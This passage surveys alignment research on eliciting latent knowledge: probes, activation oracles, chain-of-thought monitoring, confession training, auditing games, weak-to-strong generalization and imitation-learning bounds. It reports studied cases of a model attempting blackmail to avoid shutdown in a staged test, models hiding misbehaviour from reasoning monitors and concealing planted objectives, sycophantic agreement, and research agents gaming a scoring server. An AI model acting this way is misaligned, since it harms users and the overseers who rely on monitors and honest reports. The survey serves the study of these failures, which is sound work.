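The theorem applies only to feedback based on behaviour, so feedback based on a model's internals could also avoid it. Friedl and colleagues suggest this for future work, and other researchers have tried to read a model's beliefs with probes. If a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, researchers can read that neuron. But the concept may be a complicated function of many neurons. Researchers then have to choose between competing interpretations, one of which may in effect be a human simulator. For this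 reason, Christiano and colleagues regarded interpretability and training reporters as closely related approaches to the same problem.

### From reporters to explanations

In 2021, ARC was most interested in examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor links the two facts, perhaps through a strong connection between two neurons. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that people would find coherent. If a method could trace these reasons, training could favour the reporter whose consistency comes from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not yet define a "reason".

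ARC took up this question in 2022 under the name *heuristic arguments*. A heuristic argument is a way to estimate a quantity without proof, by treating facts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. If one camera in ten fails and one theft in ten succeeds, the first estimate of the chance that both happen is one in 100. Learning that thieves break cameras raises the estimate.

In the SmartVault, ARC would look for an explanation of why the predicted videos normally show a diamond. If the predicted video for a new plan also showed a diamond, but the usual explanation no longer accounted for it, the system would flag the plan. This would not require a reporter to answer questions, so ARC would not need a training method that produces a translator rather than a simulator.

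In 2025 ARC published a conjecture about when such explanations exist. It concerns random reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits in a way that can be undone. With 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Around one in a thousand of these, or about a thousand inputs, should give an output that also ends in ten zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for a circuit to have no such inputs. ARC conjectured, but did not prove, that every circuit with none has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and that the same check would reject almost all random circuits.

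Later that year ARC adopted the more practical target of estimating a neural network's average output by analysing its weights, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs using the same amount of computation. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as test cases for explanations of this kind. Large language models have roughly a hundred million times as many parameters.

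## Reports, reasoning traces and probes tried on real models

ARC's test networks are tiny, but other researchers have tried rougher tools on full-sized language models. Some read a model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Others read the reasoning the model writes before an answer, or ask it questions. Friedl and colleagues showed that feedback based only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, which makes activations attractive.

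### Probes for truth

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and outputs, for example, the probability that a statement is true. Training one normally requires correct labels, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues avoided labels with *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

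The language model reads each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimizes the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 every time, because it is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues also subtract the average activation of each version, so that the probe doesn't just detect the word "Yes".

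Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Putting a series of wrong answers before the question lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate. Most of the other models were not misled by the wrong answers.

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Other properties besides truth also fit the pattern. For example, "most people would believe this" usually holds for exactly one of a statement and its negation, and a probe that found this property would be a human simulator. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but that the next most prominent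 one may not be knowledge.

To find out what a probe detects, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). Each answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the question and makes systematic errors when the name is Bob. For example, when Bob's name appears in an addition problem, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

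The hardest test applied probes trained on Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. A probe scored 0% if it did no better than one trained to predict Bob's answers, and 100% if it matched one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method, which used labels, scored 75%, or 89% when the questions were no harder than in training. CCS scored 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained as its inventors intended, on all the questions.

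A probe trained only on Alice's questions could have learned to predict either the truth or the model's output. The better probes mostly learned the truth, which is encouraging for ELK in ordinary cases, though nothing in training had rewarded these models for hiding the truth from a probe. Mallen and colleagues used questions with known answers so that they could check the probes.

### Questions put to activations

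A probe answers one fixed question, while an *activation oracle* accepts any question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of a language model to take activations and a question as input and answer in words. The question contains placeholder symbols. Early in the oracle's own processing, the method changes its activation h at each placeholder to

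h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the activation under study. This adds the direction of v, scaled to the size of h. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about a model's instructions or about the text just before or after the activation. It therefore resembles ARC's reporter, and its training data have the same gap where nobody knows the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 models trained to play Taboo, where each model hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

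Another test used models that had learned facts about 100 invented people. The oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open-weight models when given only the activations for a person's name. The models themselves answered over 80% correctly when asked directly, so the oracle is a poor substitute for asking a model that isn't concealing information.

The oracle also often guesses wrong without signalling any doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) addresses two further problems. Some answers are too vague to be wrong, and others may come from *text inversion*, where the oracle reconstructs the text the model was reading and answers from that, as anyone reading the text could. To discourage text inversion, Bauer and colleagues trained the oracle on questions about the later part of a model's reasoning that are hard to answer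 from the earlier part. With this training and some technical changes, the oracle's chance-adjusted benchmark score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, but the oracle still frequently invented details.

In one version of the Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues raised this to 94.3% by asking ten times and keeping only the answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, but only 19.4% of the cases met that threshold. Requiring agreement filters out random guesses, but it would not filter out an error that the oracle makes every time, such as reporting what people would believe.

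### Words a model is ready to say

The *Jacobian lens* of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, needs no examples with known answers. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, measure how a small change to an activation affects the network's final layer at the same point in the text and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the readout is

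softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where W is the part of the model that turns its final activations into a score for each word. The result is a ranked list of the words that h makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in a typical context.

In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude must say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the readout, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replace the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changes from 8 to 6. This shows that the model uses the pattern to compute its answer, whereas a probe may find information that the model never uses.

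Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in a safety test depended partly on recognizing the test. In the staged scenario, the model learns that an executive who is having a secret affair plans to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but the lens readout contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the patterns for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

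However, a list of words doesn't show how they relate to each other. "Fraud" appeared both when a model suspected that its search results were forged and when a model was passing off a false approval as coming from a human. The lens also misses concepts without a one-word name, and a lot of processing happens outside what it reads. When the patterns it reads were removed, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, though it could no longer do most multi-step reasoning. A well-practised deception might therefore not show up in the lens, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring alignment.

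### Written reasoning

The written reasoning of current models, or *chain of thought*, is the closest thing in everyday use to the report proposed in 2016. It has no fixed format, so it could in principle disclose any kind of misbehaviour. Long calculations also depend on it, because a network has a limited number of layers and must write down intermediate results and reread them. A harmful plan that takes many steps should therefore leave some trace in the text, although a quick decision may not.

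There is evidence that the reasoning a model writes affects its later answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in the answers. An overseer who wants to know why a model acted should therefore question the same run, because a fresh copy may reason its way to a different belief.

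But the reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where the model used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Using a hint takes little calculation, so the reasoning may still be more complete on harder tasks.

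Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may make the reasoning less informative. If mentioning cheating in its reasoning lowers a model's reward, the model can gain by cheating without mentioning it, as with the hidden plagiarism. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that strong training pressure on the reasoning can lead a model to hide misbehaviour rather than stop it. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not fully solve the problem, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer.

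In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability, roughly how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, had fallen in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. One decline doesn't establish a trend, but it means developers cannot assume that this kind of monitoring will keep working from one model to the next. The goal in the 2016 paper was to find methods that keep working as capability grows. For now, reading the reasoning is often enough. Bauer and colleagues found that in many settings it gives the same insight as their oracle.

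### Asking the model directly

Asking a model what it believes would be of little use if its answers did not match its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder tested whether they match by asking 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds.

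They then fitted a single number z between 0 and 1 to each case, to stand for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision a, the assumed relation was

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α and β depend on the question. Since β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If the model's answers had nothing in common, no value of z would predict them.

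For the most capable models, z predicted answers well. Measured by improvement over chance, a single stated probability predicted answers over 90% as well as a z inferred from all the other answers. For example, if an observer could rank 90% of pairs of cases correctly using the other answers and 87% using the stated probability, where chance is 50%, the share would be 37/40, or about 93%. Stated probabilities were a much poorer guide to weak models, which also changed their decisions when the same choice was presented as a bet.

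So a capable model's stated probability is usually close to the one it acts on, at least for single decisions where it has no evident reason to mislead. This consistency does not establish honesty, because a model that answered all 16 questions from its evaluator's point of view would be just as consistent.

*Confession training* is closer to Christiano's report. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to report, after answering, how well it had followed its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer. This avoids the problem with the B + λ·Info scheme, where adding the two rewards together gave a system an incentive to misbehave and then confess.

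In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. But a judge decides whether each confession is honest, and if the judge can't detect a violation, a false denial earns the same reward as a true one. Confessions also can't reveal mistakes that the model hasn't detected.

Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on a different kind of self-report. They interrupted it during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. After this training, when nobody asked it to reflect, its dishonesty score in reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the patterns for words such as "honest" raised the score to 0.22. The training made the model behave more honestly but did not check the reflections against what the model knew.

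### Audits of a planted secret

An *auditing game* tests whether investigators can discover something a model has learned to conceal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also study its weights and training data.

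Automated auditors did worse. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and 42% when another agent combined the findings from many attempts.

The Jacobian lens also detected this objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout even when the model was asked a multiplication question, and never appeared for a model without the hidden objective. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have seen them in a list of mostly ordinary words, such as "chat" and "assistant".

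Karvonen and colleagues gave an automated auditor their oracle's descriptions of how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations. The models had learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The auditor averaged two points out of five, which meant that it identified the subject of the training but did not detect that anything was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible.

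In all these games, the researchers planted the secret themselves because otherwise they couldn't tell whether an auditor had succeeded. A secret planted by narrow training may be unusually easy to find. The training data for the secret-word models was 90% ordinary conversation to reduce this risk. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that realistic training changes a model in many more ways.

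Planted secrets are also things that people understand, such as a word or a preference for chocolate, so these tests, like ARC's better-informed labellers, can't expose a reporter that simulates the experimenters. Benchmarks for measurement tampering have the same limit.

Mallen and colleagues argue that an imperfect method is still useful if its errors are unrelated to those of other methods. If three methods each miss 30% of hidden problems independently, only 2.7% of the problems get past all three. Written reasoning and confessions are unlikely to be independent in this way, because the same model produces both, and whatever causes it to conceal something in one could also cause it to conceal it in the other. Reading activations does not depend on the model's cooperation in the same way, so it is more likely to provide independent evidence.

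## Weak-to-strong generalization: training a strong model on a weak one's labels

Another way to bring out a model's abilities is to train it on labels that are often wrong, in the hope that it will learn the task and not the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned with a future in which people train systems more capable than themselves and cannot always tell whether an answer is right. No such system existed, so they used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the more capable system. The set-up resembles sandwiching, except that the weak supervisor only supplies labels and gets no help from the strong model.

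### The experiment

1. The researchers train a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset and have it label the other half. This model is the *weak supervisor*, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. They train a large pretrained model, the *strong student*, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the *ceiling*, is an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

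Burns and colleagues measure success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half of the gap. PGR is relative to the ceiling, so even a student with a PGR of 1 would get one answer in ten wrong here.

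Training rewards the student for predicting the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, so it is not obvious that the PGR should ever be above zero.

### Results by task

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles where the model had to find the best move, and *reward modelling*, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

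| Task | PGR with plain training | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even for very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more for small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations: 10 to 20 points more |

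The *auxiliary confidence loss* lets the student disagree with its supervisor. Training normally moves the student towards the supervisor's probability w. With the confidence loss, it moves the student towards

(1 − α) · w + α · ŝ,

where ŝ is the student's own current verdict, rounded to 0 or 1, and α is the weight on that verdict. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 60% chance of being true and the student gives it 20%, which rounds to 0. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15. The student therefore becomes slightly more confident that the statement is false, where plain training would have pulled it towards 60%.

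This raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the largest student, but it made smaller students slightly worse. The rounding also relied on knowing that half of the statements in each dataset were true.

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of them, but this could be chance (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect from it at about this scale.

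The poor result on reward modelling matters most for alignment, because developers use reward models to train chatbots. The extra training, combined with stopping at the best moment, raised the PGR to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Chess was also discouraging because, for a given supervisor, the PGR fell as the student got larger. Using each model to supervise a slightly larger one reduced this problem in chess, but it helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on reward modelling.

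### Why a student can beat its teacher

The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes matters as much as the number. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and gets 600 right. If the 400 mistakes are random, no simple rule fits the labels better than the true one, so a student that already understands grammar will probably learn the true rule and get nearly every sentence right. But if the supervisor is wrong about exactly the 400 longest sentences, the student can fit all 1,000 labels by reversing its answer whenever a sentence is long. If it does, it will be right only 60% of the time.

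Burns and colleagues found this pattern with artificial labels. Students did much better than supervisors whose mistakes were random, but hardly better than supervisors whose mistakes they could easily reproduce. The mistakes of real small models fall between these two kinds. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then dropped as it learned the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes during the first pass through the data.

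*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives the same sequence mathematically for a small neural network with plenty of data. The student corrects labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the gain.

Most explanations give the student some advantage, such as a larger network or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that the student can outperform its teacher without one. In the paper's simplest case, teacher and student are identical linear models, and the student trains until it fits the teacher's labels exactly. With a limited number of labels, the student still cannot reproduce the whole teacher, and what it misses may contain more of the teacher's error than of its knowledge. The student learns too little if it has too few labels and picks up the teacher's errors if it has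 too many, and the paper calculates the range in which it outperforms the teacher. It also cites a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, who saw the gain disappear in language models when the teacher supplied too many labels.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a model in which, under some conditions, the student's error shrinks with the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. Under other conditions in the same model, the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all. Much of this theory, including *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), concerns linear models or close relatives, so its exact thresholds do not carry over to language models.

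### Two ways the experiment may be too easy

Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their experiment and the future problem, both of which could make their results too optimistic.

One difference between the experiments and supervising a superhuman model is that a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because it will have learned from a great deal of human writing. Nobody pretrains a large model to predict a smaller one, and in the experiments the largest students copied the fewest mistakes. A superhuman model might copy its supervisors' mistakes much more easily, and would then behave like the human simulator in ELK.

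To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added a sentence stating the supervisor's opinion to every question, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. Real supervisors don't write their opinions into the question, but the test shows how much the result depends on the supervisor being hard to copy.

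The other difference is that pretraining data already contain human-level answers. Online discussions of school science include questions much like those in a science dataset, so poor labels may be enough to bring out what a model learned from them. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in human writing, so it may be harder to bring out.

Burns and colleagues partly addressed this in an image classification experiment. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, supervised a newer model that had learned from unlabelled images and so had never seen the answers in pretraining. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. However, the categories were ordinary objects that people can recognize, and the student had seen many images.

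### From easy questions to hard ones

People may be able to label easy questions correctly and have trouble only with hard ones. Developers could then leave out the hard questions and train only on correct labels. *Easy-to-hard generalization* is the hope that a model trained this way will also do well on the hard questions.

Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones, using difficulty ratings based on how often people solve each puzzle. The training puzzles were all rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300. The models improved on puzzles well above the cutoff, often up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language datasets, accuracy generally rose when the training data included harder examples, even though the easy examples were also labeled correctly.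 But large models trained only on easy examples often did well too.

Removing wrong labels therefore solves only part of the problem. Friedl and colleagues proved that even perfect feedback on behaviour during training cannot guarantee an honest agent.

### Agents that search for better methods

Because PGR is a single number, a computer can score new methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared its findings with the others. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The student's main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

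Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, combines the strong model's own prediction with an estimate of how often the supervisor is wrong about similar examples. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor labels B as better and is right 65% of the time. The odds for A are then 0.8 × 0.35 to 0.2 × 0.65, a probability of about 68%, so the student trains on a label that favours A. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, uses contrast-consistent search to sort the replies into two groups. The supervisor's labels determine which group is better, and the student trains mostly on examples where the search and the supervisor agree.

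Some of this progress carried over to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the strong model's unaided predictions were unreliable.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced a gain of half a point, which could be noise. Anthropic calls the method used the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it is the one that had scored 0.78. They suspect that their way of asking Sonnet 4 for its opinion was too simple.

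During the search, the agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, and a server scored them against the correct labels. Nobody would have such labels in the case the search stands for, where people cannot answer the questions.

The agents also learned to exploit the scoring. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. On code, another ran the programs against tests and read off the results. The researchers understood these tricks, so they were able to disqualify the entries. The agents were closer to the 2016 problem than the students they trained were, in that the agents chose their actions to raise an evaluator's score.

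### Telling the model about its evaluator

Plain weak-to-strong training has no remedy for simple, regular mistakes in the weak model's labels, since the student can reduce its loss by learning them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding to each training example a description of its evaluator, including the evaluator's faults. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any in the training data and hope that the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

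In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to write about politics from progressive and conservative articles, each paired with a description that named its slant. During testing, the word "unbiased", which the model had not seen used this way, replaced the description. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the model's pairs of responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% without descriptions and 49.4% with randomly assigned descriptions.

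The same model scored 82.0% before any of this training, though it also refused more often. Evaluation-conditioned training therefore undid a little under half of the damage from the biased articles. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote those articles, which may have affected the ratings.

The other experiment used reinforcement learning. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for correcting the user and s for agreeing. The value of s was between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. If s is spread evenly over this range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so a model that does not know s gains nothing by checking the sum.

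If the description revealed s, the model could learn when honesty was rewarded. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with a description of an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random description | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct description | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages don't show that six of the nine training runs with correct descriptions worked well, while in the other three the model kept agreeing with the user.

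Harris and colleagues present the method as a possible approach to ELK, but developers must be able to describe what is wrong with their feedback. In the addition task, the description gave the exact size of the fault. Developers can't describe a fault they haven't noticed. The model might also interpret "an ideal evaluator" as a very careful person, which would make it another human simulator.

### How much of this is informed oversight?

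A positive result does show that poor labels can bring out a concept the model already has. The clearest evidence is an experiment in which Burns and colleagues trained probes on correct labels for some of the language datasets. The probes were right 72% of the time on the original large model and 78% of the time after the model was trained on the weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy. So training on the weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though many of those labels were wrong.

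Weak-to-strong generalization could help with informed oversight if it produced a better overseer. Suppose a novelist model A and its overseer B start as copies of the same pretrained model. If A can plagiarize a book from memory, B has probably memorized the book too. People who can recognize only crude plagiarism might then train B to recognize all plagiarism. As in a debate between copies, B would still lack access to a string that A had chosen at random.

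But Christiano's overseer was stronger than the agent and lacked only a particular fact. The weak supervisor makes mistakes on ordinary questions because it is a smaller, less capable model. A high PGR despite those mistakes is little evidence about a capable overseer that is missing one fact.

The labels are also fixed before the student starts to learn, so unlike A in informed oversight, the student can't produce new outputs that its supervisor will overrate. It can copy the mistakes already in the labels, but it may do best by ignoring them. If a reward model overrates one reply in 1,000, it will look nearly perfect on randomly chosen replies. But a system that tries 10,000 replies and keeps the highest-scoring one will almost certainly try some overrated ones, and is likely to pick one. Burns and colleagues did not train anything against their reward models, and they list the effect of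 doing so as an open question.

They also assume that pretrained models have no long-term goals and are not deceptive, which sets aside one of the four conditions from 2016.

Even if the student generalizes well, EleutherAI points out that confirming this takes a more reliable source of truth than ordinary human supervision. Researchers can calculate a PGR today because they have the correct labels and withhold them from the student. They could still compare a superhuman student's answers with its supervisors' answers, but a disagreement could mean either that the student was right or that it had learned the wrong thing.

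## Human imitation: what the objective guarantees

In human imitation, the standard is what a particular person would have said, so developers do not have to decide whether a strong model or its weak supervisors are right. Any departure from what the person would have said is an error, and developers can collect correct examples by asking the person.

Taylor and colleagues argued that a system that met this standard for a trusted human would do at least as well as that human would with access to the system's abilities. But the standard is hard to turn into a score. A system that pursued it literally might operate on the human's brain to find out what the human would have done. They therefore wanted a measurable objective on which better imitation always scores higher, in addition to a statistical guarantee.

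Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers the goal behind a person's actions and pursues that goal. Taylor and colleagues doubted that it would scale safely, because it assumes that people pursue their goals nearly optimally, but people are often irrational or ill-informed. Imitation doesn't need this assumption, but it copies the person's mistakes.

### Two ways to train an imitator

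One suggestion from 2016 was to train the imitator A to fool a discriminator B, which judges whether A or a human wrote each answer. The developers know who wrote each answer, so they can always give B correct feedback, which is an advantage over an ordinary overseer.

However, A only has to match the human in ways that B can detect. Suppose the human checks every reference before citing it, but B can't look anything up. A can then invent plausible references without being any easier to catch. Even a very intelligent B could not tell the human's cat pictures from ones with encrypted messages hidden in them. Using a discriminator therefore brings back the problem of informed oversight.

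The other suggestion was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each answer into a short code and rebuild it from that code. It produces new answers by decoding random codes. Training it requires working backwards from an answer to the hidden choices that led to it, so it can efficiently imitate a person only with "reversible" algorithms. Taylor and colleagues called this a fairly strict limitation.

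For example, a person might pick two large primes and write down their product. This takes one multiplication, but working backwards means factoring the product. If the person also wrote down the primes, working backwards would be easy. Taylor and colleagues asked whether adding information in this way could make other tasks reversible.

### How errors grow with length

Much of what researchers have proved about imitation concerns *behaviour cloning*, where a system learns to predict an expert's next action from records of the expert at work. If a car trained this way on a driver's records makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, it has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake over 100 steps. If a mistake takes the car out of its lane, the records contain no examples of how to get back, because the driver never left the lane, and the car may get every later step wrong.

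*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. A system that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. For the car, this is 100² × 0.001 = 10. In some tasks, errors do grow with the square of the number of steps.

Their remedy, DAgger, collects corrections in the situations the learner gets into. The car drives, the expert says what to do at each point it reaches, and the car trains again on all the data. If the car errs with probability ε in these situations, the bound falls to uTε, where u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the bound for the car is 0.1. (DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant.) But if even the expert cannot recover from a wrong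 turn, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than the square of T, even if it can question the expert.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning can do much better under other assumptions. They train with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalizes the learner by −log p when it gave probability p to the expert's actual action. Adding up these penalties gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so training matches complete sequences and not just separate steps. If the expert's policy is one of N candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

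D² ≤ 2 · log(N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and D, the Hellinger distance, measures how much the learner's sequences differ from the expert's. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, D is at most about 0.06. If someone scores each finished text from 0 to 1, the learner's average score is at most 0.06 below the expert's, however long the texts are.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer episodes did not make the imitator worse. But the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the episode length if every step adds to the score and the expert acts partly at random. This case is relevant to human imitation because people do not always answer the same question in the same way.

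The bound also requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates, and probably no neural network matches a person exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines this case. Even if the best candidate has a D² of ε², training with the logarithmic loss may pick one whose D² grows in proportion to ε² times the length. With ε² = 0.0001 and a length of 1,000 words, that is about 0.1, ignoring constants.

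The data contains enough information to avoid this growth, but the known method is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up a loss for each word has the same problem in the worst case. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can fully remove it, even for simplified language models.

Imitating movements can be harder than imitating text. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially when actions are quantities such as steering angles, even in systems that seem easy to control. If a deviation grew by 10% at every step, it would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Demonstrations that vary enough can prevent this exponential growth in stable systems.

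### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

These bounds limit average errors, whereas Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that eventually makes no significant mistakes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) comes closer. Its imitator learns while it works, in a world that never restarts, and can hand any decision to the human.

The imitator keeps a set of hypotheses about how the human chooses actions, and gives each a weight that depends on how well it has predicted the human so far. A hypothesis is leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. At every step, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it, and asks the human with the remaining probability. Here is an invented example with two leading hypotheses about how someone handles an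 email.

| | Accept | Decline | Delete | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% | – |
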